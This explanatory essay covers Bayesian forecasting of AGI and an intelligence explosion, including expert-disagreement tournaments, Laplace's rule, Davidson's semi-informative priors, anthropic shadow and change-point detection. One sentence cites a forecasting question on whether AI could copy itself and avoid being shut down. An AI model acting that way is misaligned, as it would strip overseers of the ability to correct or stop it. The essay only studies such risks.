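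The analyst then listens twice a day for ten days and hears nothing. Blum and Paté-Cornell put the chance of silence at a working listening station at 80% if the fleet was on the open ocean and 50% if it was near Manila, a likelihood ratio of 1.6 in favor of the open ocean. As the silence continued, an attack on Manila became less likely and an attack on Oahu slightly more likely. Even on 6 December, the analyst would have given only a 2.5% probability to an attack on Oahu within the next seven days.

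Yet the best decision in the model was to issue an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack. Blum and Paté-Cornell treated an unexpected strike on Oahu as 100,000 times as bad as issuing an alert, so an alert was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such a strike by more than about 1 in 100,000.

This shows well that an alarm can deserve action while it is still probably wrong, but it is poor evidence that the method would have worked in 1941. The alert depends heavily on the cost of a missed attack, and Blum and Paté-Cornell found no document that stated the costs, so they relied on their own sense of history. They also knew what had happened. The priors matter a great deal as well. Theirs gave a 71% probability of an attack on Manila by 11 December, but the figure would have been 16% if the analyst had started with every target and degree of urgency equally likely. As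 they point out, an analyst cannot learn from the calculation that the priors are wrong. The real Office of Naval Intelligence took the silence to mean that the carriers were still in home waters.

An analyst also can't get an alert for an attack that isn't already on the list. A US Army analysis from July 1941 listed the places Japan might try to occupy and didn't mention Hawaii. Blum and Paté-Cornell added Oahu because later memos warned that Japan might act "unpredictably".

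An intelligence explosion would be harder to model in this way. A fleet's top speed limits where it can be after each half-day, but nobody knows of a comparable limit for AI research. The model also assumes that an attack will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never strictly false. That assumption was reasonable in late November 1941, but people disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen at all.

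### How far apart informed people are

If well-informed people had similar priors, it would matter less that the priors were subjective. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether they do, for several threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics or "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. They made forecasts, explained them, and had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another.

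The median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. An alarm about extinction with a likelihood ratio of 19 would raise the median expert's probability to 37% and the median superforecaster's to 7%.

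Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's mind much. They find this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians patiently weighing evidence, but less so if people were seeking to confirm what they already thought, on questions where they could not be proved wrong for decades.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller and more intensive design in April and May 2023, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The institute recruited 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts whom the institute found through the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks,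 the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of such a catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The gap shows that disagreement can survive long and careful discussion, but it doesn't measure the spread of expert opinion, because the institute picked these people for their disagreement. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed on a good deal, including that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, to which the sceptics gave a 90% probability and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed about how quickly this would come and what it would lead to. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 in the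 concerned group.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of reference class. The sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the arrival of a more intelligent species, which has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

Newer surveys have not narrowed the range much, though they ask about different things. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who answer new forecasting questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives experts' figures for an AI-related catastrophe. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk by the Delphi method, answering in rounds and seeing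 the group's answers between rounds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the views of an audience at Harvard University with those of AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

| Who answered | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of human power | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| Harvard audience | Much the same | Median in the 40–60% band, mean 50.5% |
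| Experts cited by the Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related catastrophe | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |
| Delphi panel of the MIT AI Risk Initiative | Catastrophic outcome within five years | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

Much of the difference between the last two rows probably comes from the word "catastrophe". According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the Delphi study's definition included losses of more than $100 billion and civilisation-scale damage to privacy. The question in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is about an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The choice of respondents also matters. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paper on the Delphi study, similarly warns that people who volunteer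 for such surveys may be more worried than experts in general.

None of these figures is a prior for an intelligence explosion, which could happen without a catastrophe. A question in the 2022 tournament came a little closer, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and the experts gave it 9%. The gap is smaller than on some of the catastrophe questions, but a likelihood ratio of 19 would still raise the two probabilities to 16% and 65%.

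### Why evidence may not bring people together

In many fields, people with different priors come to agree as data accumulate. Suppose two managers have different opinions about drug use in a company. One is as confident as someone who has already seen 100 employees, 1 of them a user. The other is as confident as someone who has seen 100 employees, 20 of them users. They then see accurate results for further employees, 2% of whom are users. To get each manager's new estimate, add the imaginary employees to the real ones:

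| Employees tested | First manager's estimate | Second manager's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 2.2% |

De Finetti explained why this works. If both people think that the order of the results doesn't matter, and neither has ruled out the true frequency in advance, the observed frequency eventually outweighs their priors. This is why scientists often don't need to worry much about priors. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, point out that the prior matters far more for existential risks, where evidence is sparse.

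For a one-off transition, only the first row of the table applies. People can still learn from indirect signs, such as AI systems taking over more AI research. But if two people agree on a sign's likelihood ratio, they multiply their odds by the same number, so the ratio between their odds stays the same. The sceptics' initial median of 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% differ by a factor of 333 in odds, and would still differ by that factor after any evidence whose strength both groups agreed on.

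The two could still end up with similar probabilities, because odds of 100 to 1 and 33,300 to 1 both mean near certainty. Four independent alarms, each with a likelihood ratio of 19, would raise even the 0.1% sceptic's probability to 99%. But four signs of fast AI progress may not be independent, because they may all reflect one underlying trend.

The same news can also drive people further apart if they disagree about what it means. Suppose one person starts at 20% and another at 2%, and an AI company reports that its research has doubled in speed. The first thinks this report is five times more likely if an explosion is coming than if not, and moves to 56%. The second thinks companies would report this either way, and stays at 2%. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of podcast interviews with prominent optimists and pessimists about AI, suggests that this kind of disagreement is common.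 It found that the two sides differ mainly in their forecasts and their ideas about what causes what, and much less in their values.

To find out how much evidence would narrow the gap between the two groups, participants in the 2023 collaboration looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift both groups the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The sceptics cared most about evidence on lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned group cared most about progress in making AI do what people intend.

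Robert Aumann showed that rational Bayesians can't disagree if they share the same prior, all know one another's posteriors, and know that they know them. But *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is problematic. For a one-off transition, people are trying to overcome the differences in their priors, so they can't assume the priors are identical.

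Forecasts are easier to check when the question will be settled sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81% or more to AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30% or less. That question will be settled by 2040 at the latest. It is less clear whether accuracy on such questions predicts accuracy about the larger transition. The institute found that accuracy on the first 38 questions from the 2022 tournament was unrelated to participants' views on existential risk.

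### Whether a guess can justify a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster needs either past cases or a tested theory, and that calling an estimate a credence only excuses the forecaster from explaining it. They read the reasons that tournament participants gave and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI. Averaging many such forecasts doesn't help if the forecasters share a bias. They suspect the bias is upward, because people often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world.

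Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about how policymakers interpret these estimates. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then read as vague fears again. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

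One reply is that a judgement without a number also contains a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to restrict AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase existential risk. They are comparing two probabilities on the same thin evidence. A reader commenting under the essay similarly says that if the forecasts are so unreliable, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. This is a reasonable political principle about who has to give reasons, but it doesn't make either outcome more likely.

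Another reply is that stating probabilities as numbers reveals disagreements that would otherwise stay hidden. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, reported a survey in which 23 NATO officers attached widely different percentages to phrases such as "probably" and "little chance". Khan's 15% is a better example than Narayanan and Kapoor allow, since without the number nobody would have noticed how differently she and they used the word "optimist". In the 2023 collaboration, too, only the numbers showed that the sceptics and the concerned group agreed about the arrival of powerful AI but disagreed about what would happen afterwards.

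Defenders of such estimates also point to markets. Investors price the risk of a particular company's bankruptcy every day, even though a company can usually go bankrupt only once. The comparison is only partly fair, because investors can study thousands of other bankruptcies and they lose money when they are wrong.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests avoiding false precision by reporting a lower and an upper probability, called "belief" and "plausibility". For example, if you know that one side of a six-sided die has a star, and that three other sides may or may not have one, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and at most 4 in 6. A single figure would hide how little you know about the die. CSET thinks the uncertainty about AI risk is mostly of this kind, and comes from ignorance rather than chance.

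Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to credences is strongest when one person's credence has to bind other people. They don't object to credences in principle, or to private use of them. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, and Narayanan co-authored the paper on the 339-expert panel. Someone deciding whether to believe an alarm needs a prior, and can use 2% without convincing anybody else. But if a government restricts a company based on that 2%, it can offer an owner whose prior is 0.1% only the arguments that led to the number.

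## Estimating a hazard rate from years without the event

If a transition has never happened, a forecaster can still estimate its hazard rate from the time that has passed without it. The hazard rate is the probability per year that the event occurs now, given that it has not occurred yet. For example, researchers have been trying to build AGI since the 1956 Dartmouth conference that founded the field of AI, and by late 2026 they had gone 70 years without success. A hazard rate estimated from those years can serve as a prior, and other people can at least check the arithmetic.

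Dividing the number of events by the number of years gives 0/70, and no warning can raise a prior of zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to avoid this problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace divided time into trials, such as days. Each trial has the same probability p of producing the event. Nobody knows p, so he treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the event has never happened, the calculation is short:

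1. For a given p, the probability of n quiet trials in a row is (1 − p)^n.
2. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1).
3. By the same reasoning, the probability of n + 1 quiet trials in a row is 1/(n + 2).
4. Dividing the second average by the first gives the probability that the next trial is quiet, given n quiet ones so far. It is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

The event therefore has a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next trial. A forecaster would get the same answer by adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without, and taking the frequency. The probability that the event does not occur in any of the next m trials is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

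In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied this rule to AGI. Sixty-four years had passed without AGI from 1956 to 2020, and 16 more remained until the end of 2036. The rule gives a 65/81 probability of no AGI by then, leaving a 20% chance that it arrives. Davidson rejected this estimate because the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten.

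### Why the length of a trial matters

Another fault of the rule is that its answer depends on how the observation period is divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate this with an imaginary region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. One seismologist treats the decade as a single trial and estimates a 2/3 probability that the next ten years will also have no earthquakes. Another treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21.

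| Length of a trial | Chance of a quiet decade before any data | Chance of another quiet decade after one |
|---|---|---|
| Decade | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Year | 1/11 | 11/21, or 52% |
| Month | 1/121 | 121/241, or 50.2% |
| Ever shorter | Approaches 0 | Approaches 1/2 |

Both seismologists have the same data, but they disagree because assuming that "every value of p is equally likely" for a decade is different from assuming it for a year. Someone who gives each separate year a 50% chance of an earthquake would be almost certain that one will happen within a decade.

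Sevilla and Erdil recommend the last row, where the trials become infinitely short. If T years have passed without the event, then

P(no event in the next t years) = 1/(1 + t/T)

The estimate no longer depends on whether we count time in days or decades. After T years without the event, it gives a 50% chance that the event occurs within the next T years. For AI research from 1956 to 2026, T is 70, so the chance of ten more years without AGI is 1/(1 + 10/70), or 87.5%, and the chance of AGI within ten years is 12.5%.

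This formula still counts a success that was never observed. Sevilla and Erdil first looked for a prior on the hazard rate that stays the same whatever unit of time one uses. They found one, but if the event has never happened, it puts unlimited weight on rates close to zero and gives no usable answer. They fixed this by adding a virtual success, and they warn that the result is too high if there is good reason to expect a long wait. They also advise against using the formula to forecast much further ahead than the record goes back.

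These choices matter less when more events have been observed. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or above in Chile before 2030. Using only the last three such earthquakes, they got 62% from their approach and 76% from Laplace's rule with monthly trials. Using 14 earthquakes, going back to 1906, they got 56% from their approach and about 60% from Laplace's rule with yearly trials. AGI has no past events, so an estimate for it depends on these choices more than either earthquake estimate does.

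### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's solution was to turn the assumptions hidden in Laplace's rule into four inputs that a forecaster has to choose:

1. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the very first trial. Laplace's rule sets it at 50%. Davidson's central choice for the first year of AI research is 1/300.
2. The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. Starting from 1/100, a hundred failures lower it to 1/1,100 with a tenth of a virtual success, to 1/200 with one, and to 1/110 with ten. Davidson mostly uses one.
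3. The start date is when failures begin to count, usually 1956.
4. The trial definition determines what counts as one attempt. The simplest choice is a calendar year.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N, and there have been n failures and v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n/v). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1.

Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and 64 failures, its chance of arriving in 2021 is 1/364. If it doesn't, the chance for 2022 is 1/365, and so on down to 1/379 for 2036. The probability of failing every time is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 363/379, or 95.8%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 4.2%. (Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors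 over AI timelines"* (2022), an otherwise helpful guide to the method, gives 4% as the first-trial probability. That is the result, and anyone who used it as the input would get 15%.)

A first-trial probability of 1/300 amounts to having believed in 1956 that AGI had even odds of arriving by 2255. Davidson chose it by comparing AGI with several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious research field was trying to build, and calls all of these arguments fairly weak. The preferred range runs from 1/1,000 to 1/100. The table adds one more extreme value, and shows what an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 19 would do to each result:

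| First-trial probability | Yearly chance after 64 failures | AGI by 2036 | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% | 65% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% | 46% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,064 | 1.5% | 22% |
| 1/3,000 | 1/3,064 | 0.5% | 9% |

The 64 years of failure barely change the lower rows. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would take thousands of years would hardly be surprised that it hadn't arrived by 2020. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is weak evidence against AGI by 2036, and that within this method an estimate much below 5% has to come mainly from an initial belief that AGI is very hard. So the years without AGI do little to narrow the gap between people who started with very different estimates.

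The start date matters less, at least when the first-trial probability is low. With Davidson's 1/300, counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain became affordable, would raise the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Under Sevilla and Erdil's formula, the same change would raise the chance in the ten years after 2026 from 12.5% to 28%.

### Counting trials in compute

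Some calendar years contain far more research than others, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers had spent on AI. This raises the central estimate from 4% to 8%. A third definition, a 1% increase in the amount of computation used to develop the largest AI system so far, raises the estimate further.

Davidson needed a way to convert compute into time. His benchmark was a research field that grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. Such a field doubles its accumulated effort about every 16 years. One of his central assumptions is that five doublings of compute are equivalent to one doubling of research effort.

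Between 1956 and 2020, the price of computation fell by a factor of 10^11, and spending on the largest system rose from an assumed $1 to about $4.6 million for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Together, these changes amount to nearly 59 doublings of compute, equivalent to about 190 years in the benchmark field. Davidson expected prices to fall by another factor of 100 by 2036 and spending on the largest system to reach between $100 million and $100 billion, which would add the equivalent of another 36 to 69 years.

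So the sixteen years to 2036 contain 36 to 69 trials instead of 16. The past also contains more failures, 190 instead of 64. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the extra failures lower the chance per trial only from 1/364 to about 1/490. This gives a 7% to 12% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson averaged this estimate with those from three other ways of using compute, based on speculative comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and arrived at 15%.

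To reach an overall estimate, Davidson gave initial weights of 30% to each of the three trial definitions and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, then adjusted these weights to account for AGI not having been built by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other inputs that seemed plausible gave chances from 1% to 18%. Davidson acknowledges setting the initial weights by intuition.

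The simpler versions, including Laplace's rule and Sevilla and Erdil's formula, all assume that the event is certain to happen eventually. A forecaster who thinks it might never happen has to add a probability that it is impossible. Starting with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible, which rises to 23% after 64 years without AGI, lowers the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%.

### The same rule applied to 2027

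Davidson's 8% is now best read as a historical estimate. It was reasonable for someone isolated since 1956 who had received only yearly figures on researchers and compute and the news that AGI had not arrived. Updating the calendar-year version with the years without AGI up to 2026 gives a chance of 1/370, or about 0.3%, for 2027. Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives 1.4%.

On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg's provisional estimate was 65%, up from an earlier 50%. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes minimal AGI as AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific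 theories and symphonies, and Legg expected it three to six years later. Legg proposes testing for minimal AGI with a large set of ordinary human tasks. If a system passes them all, teams with full access to it would spend months looking for something it can't do.

Davidson's AGI, which matches any human at virtually any task, is closer to Legg's full AGI. A stricter definition can move a forecast by decades. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on whether anyone will be able to score such predictions, reports that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a median date of 2050 in a spring 2026 survey. The panel's definition required AI to outperform the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

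To move from 0.3% to 65%, a person needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 700, slightly more than two independent alarms as strong as the positive drug test would provide. But the comparison exaggerates the disagreement. If minimal AGI arrived in 2027, Legg's timetable would put full AGI between 2030 and 2033, well inside the period Davidson was forecasting. Moving from Davidson's overall 8% to 65% takes a likelihood ratio of only about 21.

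The evidence would have to come from how capable AI systems already are and how quickly they are improving, which Davidson's method deliberately leaves out. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made the near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. As of late 2026, the omission is much more likely to make them too low.

The strength of the evidence depends on how often AI would look as capable as it does now if minimal AGI were *not* about to arrive. Suppose AI would look this capable in nearly every possible history in which minimal AGI arrives in 2027. If it would also look this capable in one in ten of the other histories, the likelihood ratio is about 10, and the probability rises from 0.3% to only 3%. For the probability to reach 65%, AI would have to look this capable in only about one in 700 of the other histories.

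Arrival in 2028 or 2029 is particularly hard to rule out, because the world in 2026 would look almost the same as if minimal AGI were going to arrive in 2027. Suppose we knew that minimal AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2031 but had no evidence about which year. The five years have nearly equal priors, so 2027 would get about 20%. Raising that to 65% would take further evidence that favors 2027 over the other four years by a factor of about 7. High confidence that minimal AGI is near is therefore much easier to justify than high confidence in a particular year.

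In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little, superforecasters most of all. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months. This is a reason to take a forecast like Legg's seriously, and also to move some of the 65% into 2028 and 2029.

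### Choosing a time window

A hazard rate doesn't become a base rate until someone chooses a time window. Suppose the hazard of an intelligence explosion is 2% a year, and a detector with a likelihood ratio of 19 sounds an alarm. If the question is whether the explosion begins within a year, the prior is 2% and the posterior is 28%, exactly as in the drug test. Other windows give other answers:

| Window | Prior | Posterior after an alarm |
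|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.006% | 0.1% |
| One month | 0.17% | 3% |
| One year | 2% | 28% |
| Ten years | 18% | 81% |

The hazard rate and the likelihood ratio are the same throughout, so the probability that an alarm is false can't be determined without a date for the alarm.

The monthly row is less worrying for anyone designing a detector than it looks, because it assumes a worse detector than the yearly row does. A detector read every month with a false-alarm rate of 5% per month would raise at least one false alarm in 46% of quiet years, compared with 5% for the yearly detector. To match the yearly detector, its monthly false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.4%. Its likelihood ratio would then be about 220, and the posterior for the month would be 27%, almost the same as for the yearly reading. The false-alarm rate must also be matched to the reading interval when the hazard rate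 serves as the prior for detecting a change in a stream of data, where readings may arrive daily.

The prior's window must also match the period covered by the detector's warning. Suppose a certain sign usually appears some time in the five years before an explosion. It may be excellent evidence that an explosion will begin within five years, but almost useless for telling whether it will begin this month or next. At a hazard of 2% a year, the five-year prior is 9.6%, and a sign with a likelihood ratio of 19 for that window would raise it to 67%. Applying the same ratio to a monthly prior would overstate how well the sign predicts the month.

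### What quiet years can rule out

Estimating a hazard from zero events takes many assumptions, so it can be more useful to ask which hazards the record excludes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) did this for natural causes of extinction, such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions, in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. At a constant hazard of μ per year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Our species has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly hazard were 1 in 14,000, the probability of surviving that long would be about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would be one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true hazard is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

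The same method constrains the hazard rate for AGI much less, because the record is only 70 years long. With a constant hazard of 3.3% a year, the chance of 70 years without AGI would be one in ten. At 6.6%, it would be one in a hundred. Any rate from zero to about 3% is easily compatible with the record. Even at 3.3%, an alarm as accurate as a drug test would raise the probability of AGI in the coming year to only 39%.

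That last figure is reassuring only if the hazard was constant, and there is little reason to think it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if the hazard varies, the record limits only its average. Suppose there was no chance of AGI for the first 65 years and a 20% chance in each of the last five. The probability of seeing no AGI would still be 33%, so 70 years without AGI can't rule this out. For the same reason, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer no guarantee about dangers that our ancestors didn't face, such as nuclear war.

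Laplace's rule and similar rules lower the estimated hazard rate with each year that passes without the event. This is sensible for an earthquake zone we know nothing about. For a research project, the hazard rate may rise instead, because a year without success can still bring success closer.

Davidson tested this by modelling AGI as a set of separate achievements, all necessary. The yearly chance of success then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly falls. If the chance of success within the first hundred years stays the same as before, the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. The change is modest because the model contains no information about how many achievements researchers had completed by 2020. The estimate would be very different if we knew that only one remained, or that ninety did.

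The hazard can also rise with each failure if people think they know roughly where the search ends. In one of Davidson's compute models, AGI needs somewhere between 10^21 operations, enough to run a human brain for about two weeks, and 10^41, an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution. Each of the 20 powers of ten gets a 4% chance, and the remaining 20% covers the possibility that even evolution's total is too little. If researchers have passed ten powers of ten without success, 60% of the original probability remains, so the chance for the next one is 4/60, or 6.7%, up from 4% for the first. This model gave AGI a 15% to 29% chance by 2036, higher than any of the others, but it would be badly wrong if the two endpoints were.

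### Events that leave no observers

A record without the event may also be misleading if the event would have killed everyone who could have recorded it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people underestimate such dangers because they can only look back on a past they survived.

In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a volcanic catastrophe has a 50% chance of occurring in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Half of all possible histories contain no catastrophe, and another 5% contain one that humanity survives. Among the histories in which people still exist, the share with a catastrophe is 5/55, or 9%, which understates the true risk by a factor of 5.5. As the chance of survival approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. They conclude that we should have no confidence in historical frequencies for events that would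 certainly wipe out humanity.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence that the danger is low. Imagine 100,000 planets where the catastrophe has a 50% chance in each period and 100,000 where it has a 10% chance. As before, life survives one catastrophe in ten. After ten periods, the numbers are roughly these:

| | 50% planets | 10% planets |
|---|---|---|
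| Life survives | 253 | 38,942 |
| Life survives and the record shows exactly one catastrophe | 98 | 3,874 |

A survivor who finds one catastrophe in ten periods is about 40 times more likely to live on a planet with a 10% chance of catastrophe per period than on one with a 50% chance. Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors on the dangerous planets typically find few catastrophes, but there are very few such survivors. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel, so the observed frequency in a long record is a fair guide to the true one.

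The argument depends on whether people may treat their own survival as evidence, given that they couldn't have observed anything else. Thomas compares an inhabitant of Earth with an imaginary Martian whose life never depended on Earth's volcanoes. The Martian can clearly learn from Earth's long survival that the volcanoes are not very deadly. The inhabitant of Earth knows the same facts, and it is hard to see why she should draw a different conclusion just because she is the one who would have died. Thomas's case seems stronger than the case against treating survival as evidence.

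Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accepted that there could be a bias and calculated its size. They found that their upper limits on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two if humans became able to study their own past through a chance development, however rare. This is because, at a high extinction rate, the few species that gained this ability would have done so early and would see a short history. The record of survival becomes useless only if the development always takes a fixed time close to the full 200,000 years, which they consider implausible.

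For an intelligence explosion, the problem arises only if the explosion would leave no one to notice it. Even then, its effect depends on the method. If Ćirković and colleagues were right, the 70 quiet years would be no evidence, and a forecaster who started with a yearly chance of 1/300 would go back from 1/370 (0.27%) to 1/300 (0.33%). Sevilla and Erdil's formula has no starting estimate, so it would give no answer without the quiet years.

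## Detecting a single change as data arrive

A hazard rate gives the chance that a transition begins this month. Someone watching for the transition also has this month's data, and must decide whether to raise an alarm now or wait for more data. Quickest change detection is the mathematical theory of that decision. It grew out of factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, when inspectors wanted to know as early as possible that a process had gone wrong. Engineers now use it to detect epidemics, earthquakes and computer network intrusions.

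The theory fits a one-off transition better than the drug test does, because it concerns one change at an unknown time. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, describe the basic setting as a single run. The observer sounds one alarm, which is either true or false, and what happens afterwards doesn't count. The theory uses three terms:

- The change point is the unknown moment at which the process that generates the data changes. Readings follow one probability distribution before it and another after it.
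- A stopping rule determines, after each reading, whether to sound the alarm or keep watching. It can use only the readings so far.
- The detection delay is the time from the change point to the alarm. An alarm before the change point is false.

*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) illustrates the problem with simulated readings that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At step 500 the mean rises to 0.1, a shift too small to see in a plot of the readings. The detection rule calculates the probability that a change has occurred. This probability stays near zero until step 500, then climbs and passes the alarm threshold of 80% at about step 1,000. The delay is long because each reading after the change adds only 0.005, on average, to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so 500 readings produce a ratio of only about 12.

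All these methods detect a change only after it has begun. To get warning of an intelligence explosion, an observer would have to watch for an earlier change, such as a speed-up in AI research, and judge separately how likely that change is to lead to an explosion.

### Shiryaev's rule

In the early 1960s the mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved the version of the problem that has a prior. He assumed that the hazard rate has the same value, ρ, at every step. Let p be the probability, given the readings so far, that the change has already occurred. With each new reading the observer does three things:

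1. Allow for the chance that the change has just happened, which raises p to p + (1 − p)ρ.
2. Turn this into odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio of the new reading.
3. Turn the result back into a probability, and sound the alarm if it is at least 1 − α.

The first step adds a little prior probability at every reading, so p never falls to zero, even after a long record with no sign of a change. The second step is Bayes' rule, as in the drug test.

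Suppose an observer takes one reading a month of some indicator of AI progress and classifies it as high or ordinary. In these invented figures, 10% of readings are high before the change and 50% after it, so a high reading has a likelihood ratio of 5 and an ordinary one a likelihood ratio of 0.56. The hazard is 2% a year, or 0.17% a month. The observer starts at p = 0, and the first reading is high. Step 1 raises p to 0.17%, and step 2 raises it to 0.8%. The next five readings are also high, and they raise p to 5%, 21%, 57%, 87% and 97%. With α at 5%, the alarm sounds in the sixth month. If the sixth reading had been ordinary, p would have fallen from 87% to 79%, and the observer would have kept watching.

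The probability of a false alarm is then at most α. Whatever readings set off the alarm, the probability at that moment that the change has not yet occurred is at most α, and the overall probability of a false alarm is an average of these probabilities. Since this rule always sounds the alarm eventually, α limits the share of alarms that are false, which was 72% in the drug test. Shiryaev also proved that if the threshold makes the probability of a false alarm exactly α, no other rule with a false-alarm probability of at most α has a shorter average delay.

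Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations show what a stricter limit costs. The average moves from 0 to 1, and the hazard is 1% per step:

| Alarm threshold | Probability of a false alarm | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.9% | 8.9 steps |
| 99% | 0.56% | 13.9 steps |
| 99.9% | 0.056% | 18.6 steps |

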